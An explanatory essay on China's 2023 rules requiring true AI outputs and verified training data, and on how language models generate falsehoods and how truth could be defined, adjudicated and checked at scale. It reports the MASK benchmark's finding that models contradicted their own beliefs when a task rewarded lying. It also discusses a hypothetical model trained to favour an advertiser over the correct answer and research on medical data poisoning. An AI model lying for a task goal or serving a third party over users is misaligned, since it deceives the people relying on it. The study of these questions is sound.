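# Requiring true outputs and verified training data from generative AI: what is feasible

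## How language models are made and what China's 2023 draft rules asked of them

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or code on request. Chatbots write answers using language models, which are programs trained on text to predict what comes next. Much of what they write is correct, but some of it is plausible and false, an error researchers call hallucination. Some governments have responded with rules about truth, which can require the answers to be true or require the developer to vouch for the text used to train the model.

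China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, included both demands in draft rules it published for comment on 11 April 2023. In the *Translation* (2023) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Article 4 requires content made with generative AI to be "true and accurate" and providers to adopt measures against false information. Article 7 requires providers of these systems to be able to "ensure the data's veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" for training data. The Chinese verb translated as "ensure", 保证, can also mean "guarantee".

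The draft's requirement that outputs be true was new. Huang and Curl (2023) point out in *Decoding China's Ambitious Generative AI Regulations* that the regulator's earlier rules had concentrated on harmful outputs that threatened national security. The draft would also have prohibited false answers that posed no such threat, such as a wrong height for a mountain.

The draft's penalties were less strict than its requirements. Article 5 held the provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever the system generated. When a user reported a non-compliant answer, Article 15 gave the provider three months to stop the system from generating it again, by further training or similar means. If no other law set a penalty, a provider that refused to make corrections faced suspension and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, roughly $1,500 to $15,000. Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, interpreted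 the three-month period as a sign that the authorities knew how hard the technology is to control.

### From ensuring a result to taking measures

A final text replaced the draft after three months. The regulator and six other central bodies issued it on 10 July 2023 as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). It took effect on 15 August. The table compares the draft and final provisions related to truth. Its English wording for the final text comes from AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an archive copy of a translation by China Law Translate.

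| Subject | April draft | July Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Article 4: content "shall be true and accurate" | Article 4: providers "employ effective measures" to increase accuracy and reliability, depending on the type of service |
| Training data | Article 7: providers must "be able to ensure" veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Article 7: providers "employ effective measures" to raise data quality and increase the same four properties |
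| Prohibited content | Article 4: content may not contain "false information" | Article 4: no "fake and harmful information", within a list of content that other laws prohibit |
| Bad output | Article 15: filter it, and prevent a repeat within three months | Article 14: on discovering illegal content, stop it promptly, correct the model and report; no fixed deadline |
| Account of the data | Article 17: describe its source, scale, type and quality | Article 19: explain its source, scale and type to inspectors; the list omits quality |
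| Fines | Article 20: up to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | Article 21: no separate fine; warnings, correction orders and suspension remain |

A developer breaches a duty of result whenever the required outcome does not occur, however hard it tried. A developer meets a duty of effort by taking reasonable or effective measures, even if errors remain. The draft's clause on outputs imposed both duties, requiring true content as well as measures against false content. The July text kept only the measures. The change is clearer for training data, where the four properties stay word for word and only the verb before them changes. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* (Cai, 2023), a comparison of the two Chinese texts by a lawyer at the firm Zhong Lun, shows that "able to ensure" (能够保证) was replaced by "take effective measures to raise" and "strengthen" (采取有效措施提高, 增强).

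The final rules kept one duty of result about falsehood. The Chinese text of the final Article 4 forbids services to generate (不得生成) the items on a list that still includes false information. But the list now pairs "false" with "harmful", and it ends by describing its items as content that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. On the most natural reading, an innocent mistake about a date breached the April ban but does not breach the July one. However, "harmful" is vague, and the regulator decides what it covers.

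段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*, a client note from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, attributed the change in verbs to industry feedback and a fuller appreciation of the technical obstacles to good training data and reliable output. The regulator did not explain the change. Its published answers to reporters, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, restate the softer wording without mentioning that the earlier wording was stricter. The technical explanation is therefore the lawyers' inference, though a good one given what companies and academics had been telling the regulator that spring.

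The Interim Measures are still in force. On 13 May 2026 the regulator listed 72 more generative AI services that had registered under them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). In September the regulator reported on a national campaign whose targets included the use of AI to fabricate and spread false information. It said the services behind chatbots such as Doubao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training content and output, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). Later technical documents largely determine what counts as an "effective measure". One is a national safety standard translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*. The translation's preface expresses doubt that regulators can enforce the standard's stricter parts.

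### What commentators made of the draft

Few specialists who wrote about the draft in spring 2023 thought a company could comply with it as written. Zhang called fact-checking all training data "a herculean task" and noted that Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, was already known for inaccuracies. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng (2023) reported that Chinese companies and lawyers doubted that the data clause was feasible because developers use data from the open internet, where anyone can write anything, and synthetic data, which a model produces.

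Sun and Zeng also noted that many businesses build on open-source models that other people trained, often through a chain of successive modifications. The original developers frequently do not disclose the full training data, so a company at the end of the chain cannot check the undisclosed data, however hard it tries.

According to China Policy's *juggling inhibition and incentive in AI*, several groups of Chinese experts asked the regulator to adjust or remove the truth requirements in Articles 4 and 7, and the Peking University law professor Zhang Ping thought it impractical to expect developers to verify the accuracy of training data. Zan Lingxiao, of a district prosecutor's office, argued that neither the data nor the output needs to be true, and that the law should instead make it an offence to use AI to spread misinformation.

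In *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a DigiChina forum of invited specialists, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who then sat on OpenAI's board, thought it conceivable that the data clause would force Chinese teams to develop much better filtering tools. These might eventually give them an advantage over foreign competitors. She thought it more likely that Chinese developers would struggle to assemble enough training text, the supply of which already limited how large and capable models could become. The July revision removed the strict clause before either prediction could be tested. However, a duty to improve data can also push companies to build better filters, even if they do not comply perfectly. This is roughly the aim of the final Article 7.

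In the same forum, Kimball Chen objected that language models identify patterns in text and are not trained to discern truth. That describes the training fairly, but it doesn't settle how often the answers are wrong, since a program that reproduces the patterns of mostly accurate text will mostly produce accurate sentences. Chen also objected that the draft never defined truth, so nobody could tell whether an incomplete answer would count as a false one. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued that requiring content to be "true and accurate" makes sense for text but little sense for AI-generated images, which the draft also covered.

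Caroline Meinhardt thought it uncertain how strictly the authorities could or would enforce such vague rules, but observed that the rules would give officials a powerful tool for shutting down services over privacy violations. The truth clauses would have given them a similar power, because if every provider is in breach from the first day, enforcement depends mostly on whom officials choose to pursue rather than on the text of the rule.

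### How a model is made, and where a false answer gets in

The commentators mostly took for granted how a language model works. How it works matters here because the draft placed separate duties on the data and on the answers, and much happens between the two. This section follows the process with a simple question, "On what date did China's Interim Measures take effect?" The answer is 15 August 2023.

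Developers begin by collecting text, most of it from the web. In a 2021 paper that Zhang quotes, Baidu said the material for one of its Ernie models included encyclopedias, web text, content from its own search and question-and-answer services, poetry, and specialist writing on medicine, law and finance. Software then filters the collection. It typically removes duplicates, spam and garbled pages, and it may score the rest for quality. These filters mostly check a page's form, so they can miss false statements on well-formatted pages. For example, the AGORA record of the Interim Measures is well formatted and comes from a serious archive, but its header gives 10 July 2023 as the date of enactment and 10 July 2024 as the date of proposal, an error few filters would catch. Other pages were once accurate but are now out of date. Copies of the April draft, which left the day and month of its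 commencement blank, are still online.

The next step is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "15 August 2023" might become four or five tokens. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection, which for a current model contains trillions of tokens.

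The scoring rule rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. If the model gave probability *p* to the token that came next, its penalty is −ln *p*, which is small when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten passages contain the words "the measures took effect on", that nine continue with "15 August" and one with "10 July", and that nothing earlier in the passages tells them apart. Treat each date as a single token. A model that gives probability *q* to "15 August" and the rest to "10 July" has an average penalty of

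−0.9 ln *q* − 0.1 ln(1 − *q*).

This loss is lowest at *q* = 0.9, at about 0.33. A model that was 99% sure of the correct date would have a higher loss, about 0.47. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the proportions in its data, including the errors. It helps that a model can learn that legal databases and careless forum posts continue differently, but the training rule doesn't identify which continuation is true.

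A model can also produce a false date when every sentence in its training data is true. The regulators issued the measures on 10 July, published them on 13 July and brought them into force on 15 August, and accurate pages mention all of these dates close together. Training adjusts one set of parameters on all the text instead of storing each page as a library would. If a fact appears only a few times, the model may assign a high probability to dates in the summer of 2023 but only a slightly higher probability to the right date than to the others.

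Pretraining produces a program that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. In post-training, the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers, and usually also on judgements by people or other models about which of two answers is better. The Chinese rules call this "optimization training"; Sun and Zeng note that the usual technical term is fine-tuning. Errors can enter when someone writes a wrong date into an example. Even without any factual mistakes in the training material, the people comparing answers may prefer a crisp date to "I don't know", and training on that preference makes the model more likely to give a date even where it has little basis for one. Article 8 of both the draft and the final text requires providers to give annotators clear rules and to check samples of their work for correctness. This is the only stage at which both texts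 require such spot checks. Post-training material is usually far smaller than a web crawl, so this requirement is more modest.

When a user asks the question, the model produces its answer one token at a time. The software may always choose the most probable token, or it may draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. In the invented example, drawing at random gives the wrong date one time in ten. Always choosing the most probable token gives the right date every time, but only because most of the passages were right. If most of them had contained 10 July, this method would give the wrong date every time.

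Without retrieval, a language model can draw only on its parameters, which contain nothing from after its last training text. A model whose training text ended in May 2023 could have information about the draft but not the date the final measures took effect, and it might supply a date anyway. Retrieval helps by searching for documents when a question arrives and giving the model passages to answer from. This can fill a gap in the parameters, but the answer then depends on which passage the search finds and whether the model uses it properly. The Library of Congress article opens with 10 July, the date the measures were issued, and a model given only that paragraph could easily report it as the date they took effect.

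Some retrieved pages are wrong about what the law requires. For example, the AGORA page has a machine-generated summary, marked as awaiting review, which says the measures oblige providers to "ensure content accuracy". That is close to what the April draft demanded, but the July text, further down the same page, requires effective measures to increase accuracy. A system that answered from the summary would misstate what the regulator changed between April and July.

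A developer who had verified every sentence in the training data could thus still ship a model that confuses two true dates, while a model trained on careless text may answer correctly because a search supplied the right article. The draft's two clauses on truth therefore raise separate questions. One is whether a developer can vouch for the training data at the scale on which it trains, and the other is whether it can vouch for the outputs, whatever the state of the data.

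## What "true", "accurate" and "guaranteed" can mean

China's April draft did not define "true and accurate". People who test language models use at least four standards that could fit the phrase, and an answer can meet some and fail others.

Suppose a user pastes the faulty AGORA summary into a chatbot and asks what the Interim Measures require. The chatbot answers, "Providers must ensure that their content is accurate." The answer is faithful because it agrees with the summary, but false because the summary misstates the measures. Whether it is honest depends on what the model would have answered without the summary. In a test of 100 questions, it would count as one error and lower the system's accuracy by one percentage point.

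### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes standards for what AI systems may assert. It defines a system as truthful if every statement it asserts is true, and honest if it believes every statement it asserts. Neither property implies the other. Evans points out elsewhere that a system that believes the Earth is flat can honestly say so. If a developer trained that system to describe the Earth as round anyway, its answer would be truthful but dishonest.

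Both definitions cover only what a system asserts, so a system that never answers satisfies them. Evans therefore adds that truthful systems are most useful when they are also knowledgeable and candid, meaning willing to answer as well as they can. A law that required only truth would not cover knowledge or candor, and the easiest way to comply would be to refuse more questions.

The word "believes" is awkward for a program, but *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) makes it measurable by treating a model's consistent answers to neutral questions as its belief. For each fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%, the researchers questioned the model three times in neutral terms. They also gave it a task in which a false statement would serve some purpose, such as persuading the readers of a press statement. They counted a lie if the model's statement in the task contradicted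 its neutral answers. If the two agreed but were wrong, they considered the model honest but inaccurate.

None of the models in the study's main comparison was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so a good accuracy score is poor evidence of honesty. The researchers wrote the tasks to elicit lies, and the models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates are not a good guide to ordinary use today.

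An advantage of honesty as a legal standard is that nobody has to decide what is true. The tester compares the model's answers with one another, so they could test its answers about the poverty rate without knowing the actual rate. The disadvantage is that a model could meet the standard even if all its answers were false.

### Faithfulness and accuracy

A tester can also check whether an output is faithful to its source without knowing whether the source is true. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary in which the agency rejected the vaccine would be unfaithful to the article even if the agency had in fact rejected it.

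An answer can be true but unfaithful to the text it is supposed to rely on. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user supplies a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and asks where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

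Small changes in wording can also make a false answer true. The sentence "According to the AGORA summary, providers must ensure content accuracy" is true, although the claim it reports is false. Under a strict truth rule, a developer could train its model to put "according to" in front of nearly everything, which would reduce false statements without making its answers much more useful.

Testers measure accuracy as a rate, which depends on what they count. Suppose two systems are each asked 100 questions. The first gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 30. The second answers everything, and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. The second is more accurate, with 70% of all questions right against 60%, but it gives three times as many false answers. Its error rate is 30%, while the first system's is 10% of all questions, or 14% of those it attempted. A law that required higher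 accuracy would favour the system that gives more false answers, unless the law also specified how to treat refusals.

The rate also depends on the answer key. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) notes that machine-learning researchers usually define "ground truth" by reference to some set of data. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) similarly notes that in legal usage, accuracy often means consistency with a predetermined, up-to-date dataset, and warns against equating this with truth. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found incorrect answers in the key of TruthfulQA, a widely used test, so a model that answered one of those questions correctly would lose a mark.

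Three US advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), accept that individual facts in an answer can be accurate or inaccurate, but argue that there is no clear way to apply accuracy to a model's behaviour as a whole. They compare a model to a search engine's algorithm, which nobody would call accurate or inaccurate. Their argument seems right for an unrestricted chatbot, which also writes poems and gives advice. It is less convincing for a defined task with an agreed answer key, such as giving the dates on which Chinese regulations take effect. Accuracy can be measured on such a task, but the resulting figure applies only to that task.

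### Invented, copied, outdated and misleading answers

False answers also have different causes. At a meeting summarised in *Regulating Large Language Models* (2024), a technical specialist listed incorrect training data, outdated training data and hallucination as separate causes. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found examples of the last two when it tested chatbots on personal finance. ChatGPT invented a savings product, and it directed people looking for lost pensions to the Pensions Advisory Service, which had closed.

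Many people would call both answers hallucinations, since both are plausible and false. Bang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the material in the user's request. They treat agreement with the outside world as a separate property, factuality. Their examples show how far the two can diverge:

- A model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked late in 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong, because Paris had since held the Games, but it matches the training data and so is not a hallucination.
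- A user supplies a document that places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and asks where the Games took place according to the document. The model answers Paris. That is where they took place, but the answer is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.
- A user asks about a Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model praises its collection of novels. This is a hallucination, and it is also false.

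Under this definition, a false claim copied from any part of the training data is not a hallucination either. The distinction is useful to engineers because the two kinds of error need different remedies. Training a model to decline when it is uncertain may stop it from inventing a bookshop, but it won't correct an error the model has confidently learned. The definition would be too lenient for a law, since a developer could comply by training on false text and reproducing it. A regulator would also need the training data to check an answer. Bang and colleagues did not have it for most models, so they assumed that it included Wikipedia and wrote other questions about things that do not exist. The wider meaning of hallucination is more useful for rules about outputs.

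Some answers mislead without containing anything false. The statement "In April 2023 China published draft rules requiring AI content to be true and accurate" is correct, but it would mislead a company that wants to know its current obligations, because the July text dropped the requirement. Evans and colleagues distinguish narrow truthfulness, which only rules out false statements, from broad truthfulness, which also rules out misleading ones. The broad standard protects users better but is harder to enforce, because the tester has to judge what a particular reader would have taken from the answer.

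### Five hard cases

Every test of truth takes some things for granted, and Liu and colleagues offer a way to write them down. The tester first specifies a reference world *W*, meaning whatever the answer should agree with, such as a document, a database or the real world on a certain date. A conflict policy *P* determines which source prevails when two disagree. The tester then splits the answer *y* to a question *x* into separate claims, *C*(*y*), and a truth function *T* marks each claim true, false or unknown. The answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false:

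there is a *c* in *C*(*y*) such that *T*(*x*, *c*) = false.

A single false claim makes an answer partly false, so long answers are more likely to contain an error than short ones. If each claim had an independent 99% chance of being true, an answer with one claim would be free of error 99% of the time, but an answer with 50 claims would be free of error only about 61% of the time. A rule against false "content" needs to specify whether it applies to individual claims or whole answers.

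The reference world changes over time. The statement "the Interim Measures are not yet in force" was true until 15 August 2023, when they took effect. A model that kept giving that answer would have gone from compliance to breach overnight without any change to the model itself. Retrieval would help only once someone had published the change. A dated answer, such as "as of July 2023, the measures are due to take effect on 15 August", stays true, but a reader who overlooks the date may still be misled.

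The right answer can also depend on place. A criminal jury has twelve members in England, Wales and Northern Ireland and fifteen in Scotland. If someone asks a chatbot how many jurors sit in a British criminal trial, the answer "twelve" is right for most people likely to ask but wrong for a Scottish defendant, and the chatbot may have no information about who is asking. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a test of chatbots by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, reported omissions of this kind. A complete answer gives both numbers, but listing every exception to every rule would be tedious, so somebody has to decide which exceptions are important enough to include.

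No one can check whether a forecast is true on the day it is made. Liu and colleagues' framework would exclude "rain is likely tomorrow" as too vague to refute, but include "rain is 70% likely". Even the second forecast is hard to refute from a single day, because a 70% chance of rain leaves a 30% chance of a dry day. Testers can instead examine calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches results. If a system makes 100 independent forecasts at 70%, about 70 should come true, and anything from 61 to 79 would be unremarkable. A result of 55 would be good evidence that the system is overconfident. A system's forecasts can therefore breach a standard set for the system as a whole without any particular forecast being false.

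Fiction consists largely of sentences that are false if read as reports. *HAD* (2025), a scheme for classifying hallucinations, therefore excludes artistic and creative fiction from its definition of fabrication. Whether the exclusion applies depends on the request. Liu and colleagues use the example of Freedonia, an invented country in a 1933 Marx Brothers film. A model may give Freedonia a capital in a comic story, but the same sentence is a hallucination if a user asks for the capital as a geographical fact and a retrieved document explains that the country is fictional. The exclusion also leaves a loophole, because a user can request a fictional news report and publish it as a real one. Read literally, China's April draft would have prohibited novels, because it made no exception for fiction.

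Contested judgments are harder still. In *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), a critique of a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy on AI accuracy, the US law firm ZwillGen describes asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. ChatGPT named Franklin Roosevelt, Albert Einstein and Martin Luther King. Claude and Gemini both named Roosevelt, King and Henry Ford, in different orders. ZwillGen concludes that none of the lists is wrong and none is objectively best. Still, a list that included Gandhi would be wrong, and so would a false statement about when Ford lived. A truth rule can cover the factual claims inside a judgment and require the model to present the ranking as opinion, but it can't determine whether Einstein or Ford belongs on the list.

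### Who could decide what is true

Under a legal rule, someone has to decide what outputs are checked against. Evans and colleagues discuss experts, courts, Wikipedia and markets as possible sources of judgment, and warn that political interests could capture the body that evaluates outputs.

A regulator is well placed to decide facts that official acts create. The Cyberspace Administration of China is the best authority on when its own measures took effect, and a British agency could publish the jury rules for all four nations. But a regulator would be a poor judge of which Americans are most influential, and a government that judges contested claims can punish its critics in the name of accuracy. This danger underlies the free-speech objections that Public Knowledge and the other groups raise to the American proposal. A regulator would also have trouble with facts that changed yesterday,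 unless it updated its list of correct answers every day.

Courts examine one statement at a time and hear evidence from both sides, so they are good at establishing what was true on a past date. If a law changed overnight, a court could decide a year later, with little difficulty, whether a chatbot's answer about it was correct when given. By then, however, the user has acted on the answer. Courts could review only a tiny share of what a popular chatbot produces, and a single case provides no error rate. A judge could not call a forecast false just because the event did not happen, but could decide whether the developer had any basis for it.

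Expert consensus works as a standard for settled questions, such as the approval of a vaccine. It takes time to form, and it offers little on events nobody has studied yet. If historians were polled on a contested question about Americans, a model could truthfully report which ones most historians chose, but that would be a fact about historians' opinions. Consensus can also be wrong, and a model that correctly stated a minority view would fail this standard until the experts changed their minds.

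Checking answers against cited sources is the quickest and cheapest option, and software can do much of it. But this measures faithfulness to the source rather than truth. The AGORA summary would support the false answer at the start of this section, and a document about Olympics on Mars would support an answer that describes them. Sources also help little with ranking influential people, because a model could cite something for almost any list. The method works when someone has chosen reliable, current sources for a narrow subject, so the decision again falls to a regulator, a court or a group of experts.

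Developers will have reason to please whoever decides whether an output is true. *Truthfulness standards and credibility*, a reply to Evans and colleagues, argues that a standard meant to require truth requires, in practice, answers that the adjudicator finds credible. The easiest way to score well may then be to produce convincing answers. This problem is serious when the adjudicator has only a general impression to go on, and much less serious when anyone can look up the answer, as with a date.

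Participants in an online discussion of *Truthful AI* suggested making the standards optional and letting people choose among competing evaluation bodies, which would make it harder for one political faction to capture the process. One participant replied that competition might instead divide the internet into parts, each with its own censorship and propaganda. Having several official answers about dates or jury sizes also has no obvious benefit.

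### Five things a guarantee could mean

"Guarantee" is as ambiguous as "true". The table ranks five meanings, strongest first, by how much each would let a user infer about the next answer.

| Guarantee | What would show a breach |
|---|---|
| No false output ever | One false answer |
| An error rate below a ceiling, for a defined task | More errors in a representative sample than chance would explain |
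| A duty of effort: reasonable or effective measures | Records showing that the developer omitted feasible precautions |
| A duty to aim at truth | Instructions, training rewards or internal messages that put another goal ahead of accuracy |
| A duty to disclose limits | A missing, hidden or false notice, or known weaknesses that the notice leaves out |

A single false answer breaks a promise of no false output, and testing cannot confirm that the promise will hold. Suppose a system gives a false answer once in a million questions. A test with 10,000 questions would find no false answers 99% of the time, but a service that answered 100 million questions a day would still give about 100 false answers daily. Good average performance on tests therefore cannot guarantee that a system will never give a false answer. If read literally, the April draft's clause on outputs requires that guarantee.

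A ceiling on the error rate is meaningful only if the rule specifies the task, the mix of questions, the answer key and how to count refusals. Under such a rule, one false answer is not a breach. If the ceiling is 1% and a tester finds 20 errors in 1,000 representative questions, the developer has almost certainly exceeded it, because a system exactly at the ceiling would do that badly in only about one in 300 such tests. A developer can also provide evidence of compliance: 300 questions answered without an error would show, at the usual 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. The calculation assumes that users ask questions like those in the test, which is often doubtful.

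Under a duty of effort, compliance depends on the developer's conduct rather than on the system's answers. A false answer is a reason to investigate, but the developer breaches the duty by skipping a check or leaving a known fault in place. China's July text sets a duty of this kind. Evans and colleagues propose a version that applies to individual statements. They would prohibit "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The standard would rise as technology improved. They envisage testing systems before release and judging particular statements afterwards. For the invented savings product, an adjudicator would ask whether a competent system at the time could have detected that no such product existed.

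A duty to aim at truth is weaker, because a developer that sincerely wants correct answers can satisfy it while doing hardly any testing. A developer would breach it by deliberately training a model to favour, say, an advertiser's products over the correct answer. Proving a breach requires evidence of intent, so an investigator would need internal documents or access to the training process. Tests like those of Ren and colleagues could add indirect evidence if a model contradicted its own neutral answers whenever the advertiser was mentioned, but they would not establish whether the developer intended this.

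Disclosure is the weakest standard because a developer can meet it however many false answers its system gives. A notice that the system "can make mistakes" gives users almost nothing to act on, since this is true of every chatbot. It would be useful to disclose that the system gets one in five questions about Scottish law wrong, and an investigator could compare that figure with the developer's own test results. ZwillGen prefers a related standard from consumer law, under which a company must have evidence for the claims it makes about its product. That standard would be violated by a developer that advertised 99% accuracy without having measured it, but it would require nothing of a developer that made no claims.

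The ranking is not strict. A ceiling of 40% would protect users less than a demanding duty of effort, and a developer could meet a lenient ceiling by luck. A law can also combine levels, or attach a heavy penalty to a weak duty.

A developer can make the same promises about training data, but must also decide which sentences "true" applies to. A large collection of text contains novels, out-of-date encyclopedias, and fact-checking articles that quote the claims they refute. Deleting every false sentence would remove the fiction and the claims quoted in the fact-checks. If "true" instead applies only to what each page asserts as true, someone has to identify those assertions on every page.

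## Checking the truth of training data from the open internet

To vouch for its training data, a developer would have to find and check every assertion in it, then correct or remove the false ones. There are four reasons to doubt that anyone can do this with text from the open internet: it contains too many assertions, automatic checkers make mistakes, the truth of many assertions is unsettled, and the truth of a sentence can depend on the text around it. The number of assertions is no longer the strongest of these reasons, though people usually give it first.

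### How many claims there are to check

The Russian search company Yandex trained a language model on 17.5 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The table shows how much work it would take to check that many tokens. Only the first row is a published number. The other rows depend on assumptions, and the results scale in proportion if those assumptions change.

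| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 17.5 trillion tokens | Published by Yandex |
| Words | about 13 trillion | Assumes 0.75 words per token, typical of English |
| Checkable claims | about 660 billion | Assumes one claim per 20 words |
| Time to check them by hand | about 11 billion hours | Assumes one minute per claim |
| Labour | about 5.5 million person-years | Assumes 2,000 working hours a year |
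| Wrong verdicts from an automatic checker | about 33 billion | Assumes that 5% of verdicts are wrong |

One minute per claim is a low estimate. For one of its tests of factual knowledge, Yandex had editors write the questions, other editors answer them independently, and subject experts review the specialised ones. This process must take far longer than a minute per question.

However, the total includes repeated claims. Many pages state that Paris is the capital of France, and Yandex trained on several rewritten versions of useful pages. If the average claim appears 100 times and software can recognise the repeats, about 6.6 billion distinct claims would remain. Checking them would take 55,000 person-years and cost about $2.2 billion at $20 an hour.

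Software is much cheaper. Yandex estimated that running a classifier with 8 billion parameters over its whole raw collection would take more than 200,000 hours of processor time, or about $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. The company avoided most of this expense by running cheaper filters first, then using the large classifier on only about 5% of the collection. But the classifier only assessed whether a page contained useful factual material, without looking anything up.

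A real fact-checking program would have to pick out each claim, search for evidence and compare the two. If that took 1,000 tokens per claim, the program would process about 660 trillion tokens, some 37 times as many as the model trained on. At an assumed ten cents per million tokens, this would cost about $66 million, plus the cost of the searches, which a large AI company could afford. The amount of text therefore rules out checking by people but not by software, so whether checking is feasible depends mainly on how good the software is.

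### What an imperfect checker would do

Suppose, as a guess, that 2% of the 660 billion claims are false, and that a checker gives the right verdict on 95% of true claims and 95% of false ones. It would catch about 12.5 billion false claims, miss about 700 million, and wrongly flag about 32 billion true ones. A developer that deleted every flagged claim would lose between two and three true claims for each false one it removed.

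A checker that was right 99.9% of the time would greatly improve the data, but it would still leave about 13 million false claims in the collection.

The strongest current models probably do much better than 95% on well-documented facts. They are likely to do worse on obscure ones, for which there is little evidence. Running them on hundreds of billions of claims would also cost far more than ten cents per million tokens. A checker trained on the same web pages it is checking may share their common errors.

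In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic checker on the answers of medical models. Checking training data is a similar task. The software extracts statements from a passage and looks for them in a database of medical relationships, such as which treatment goes with which disease. It caught 91.9% of harmful content. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed content and false alarms, was 85.7%, which implies that about one in five flagged passages was harmless.

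A checker with the same catch rate would miss about a billion of the 13 billion false claims in the example. A larger share of its flags would probably be false alarms, because false claims should be rarer in ordinary text than in a test designed to contain them.

Measuring a checker's accuracy also takes expert work. For *MedFact* (2025), a test of how well models fact-check Chinese medical texts, three licensed medical professionals labelled each text as correct or incorrect, marked the exact error and suggested a correction. To make the test harder, the researchers dropped the texts that all their models classified correctly. A checker would score lower on such a test than on ordinary medical pages. Because accuracy depends on how difficult the texts are, a developer can't assume that a published figure will hold for a web crawl.

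### Unsettled claims and misleading context

Even an excellent checker could not settle some claims, because the right verdict is unclear. This problem affects plain statements of fact as well as the forecasts and contested rankings discussed in the previous section. Yandex illustrates its training methods with a passage stating that Peter I founded Saint Petersburg in 1703 and that the city "remained the capital of Russia until 1918." This would be acceptable in most textbooks, but the court moved to Moscow for a few years around 1730, so a strict checker could mark the sentence false.

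A correct statement can also go out of date before the developer releases the model. Another example in Yandex's report gives the hockey player Alexander Ovechkin's age as 40, but he had turned 41 in September 2026, two months before Yandex published it.

A developer has no good way to handle unsettled claims. Deleting them would remove much of what people write about politics, history and new medical research, but keeping them would leave in claims the developer can't verify. It could label them as disputed or attach dates, but then it would be editing the training data as well as checking it.

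Deleting false sentences can also remove necessary context, since fact-checks have to quote the claims they refute. In one Yandex test question, the model has to correct a description of urbech, a nut paste, that wrongly lists shells among the ingredients. The right answer is to remove the word "shells". If a filter deleted false sentences from similar exercises, it would delete the description and keep the correction, which would then make no sense. Judging whole pages avoids this problem but can miss small errors, such as a wrong date on a page that is right overall.

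Text can also mislead without containing a wrong number. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on misleading Facebook posts that inflated the number of arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. When they varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording led models to assert that people had been arrested for arson, even when the number in the training text stayed at 24. Checking only the number against official records would have missed the problem.

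### What data filters select for

Developers already discard most of the data they collect, but this does not necessarily mean they could also discard the false part. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes filtering 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first round of filters removed about 85% of them, leaving 38.7 billion.

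A blocklist of banned words in web addresses removed roughly 1% of the documents. Other filters removed documents that were very short or very long, had too few letters and digits, or repeated themselves. A language detector kept pages in English. The software also dropped documents that had fewer than five sentences or in which at least a fifth of the sentences looked questionable. None of these rules checks whether a document is accurate, and some can remove accurate documents. A correct table of boiling points, for example, could be dropped because it contains no sentences.

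Developers also remove duplicates, which saves computation and stops a model from memorising text that appears on thousands of sites. Removing them can raise or lower the proportion of true statements in the data. In the invented example from the first section, nine passages gave the right date for the Interim Measures and one gave the wrong date. If the nine were copies of a single official notice, deduplication would leave one right passage and one wrong one. If the nine copies had given the wrong date instead, deduplication would have cut the number of wrong passages from nine to one.

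The more sophisticated filters are quality classifiers. Typically, a strong language model scores a sample of pages, and a smaller model learns to predict those scores and then scores the rest. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) did this line by line, using GPT-4o mini to label the sample. Small models trained on the filtered text scored higher on HellaSwag, a test of identifying the most plausible continuation of a scene, with up to 25% less data. This is good evidence that filtering made the text more useful for training, but very little evidence that it made the text truer.

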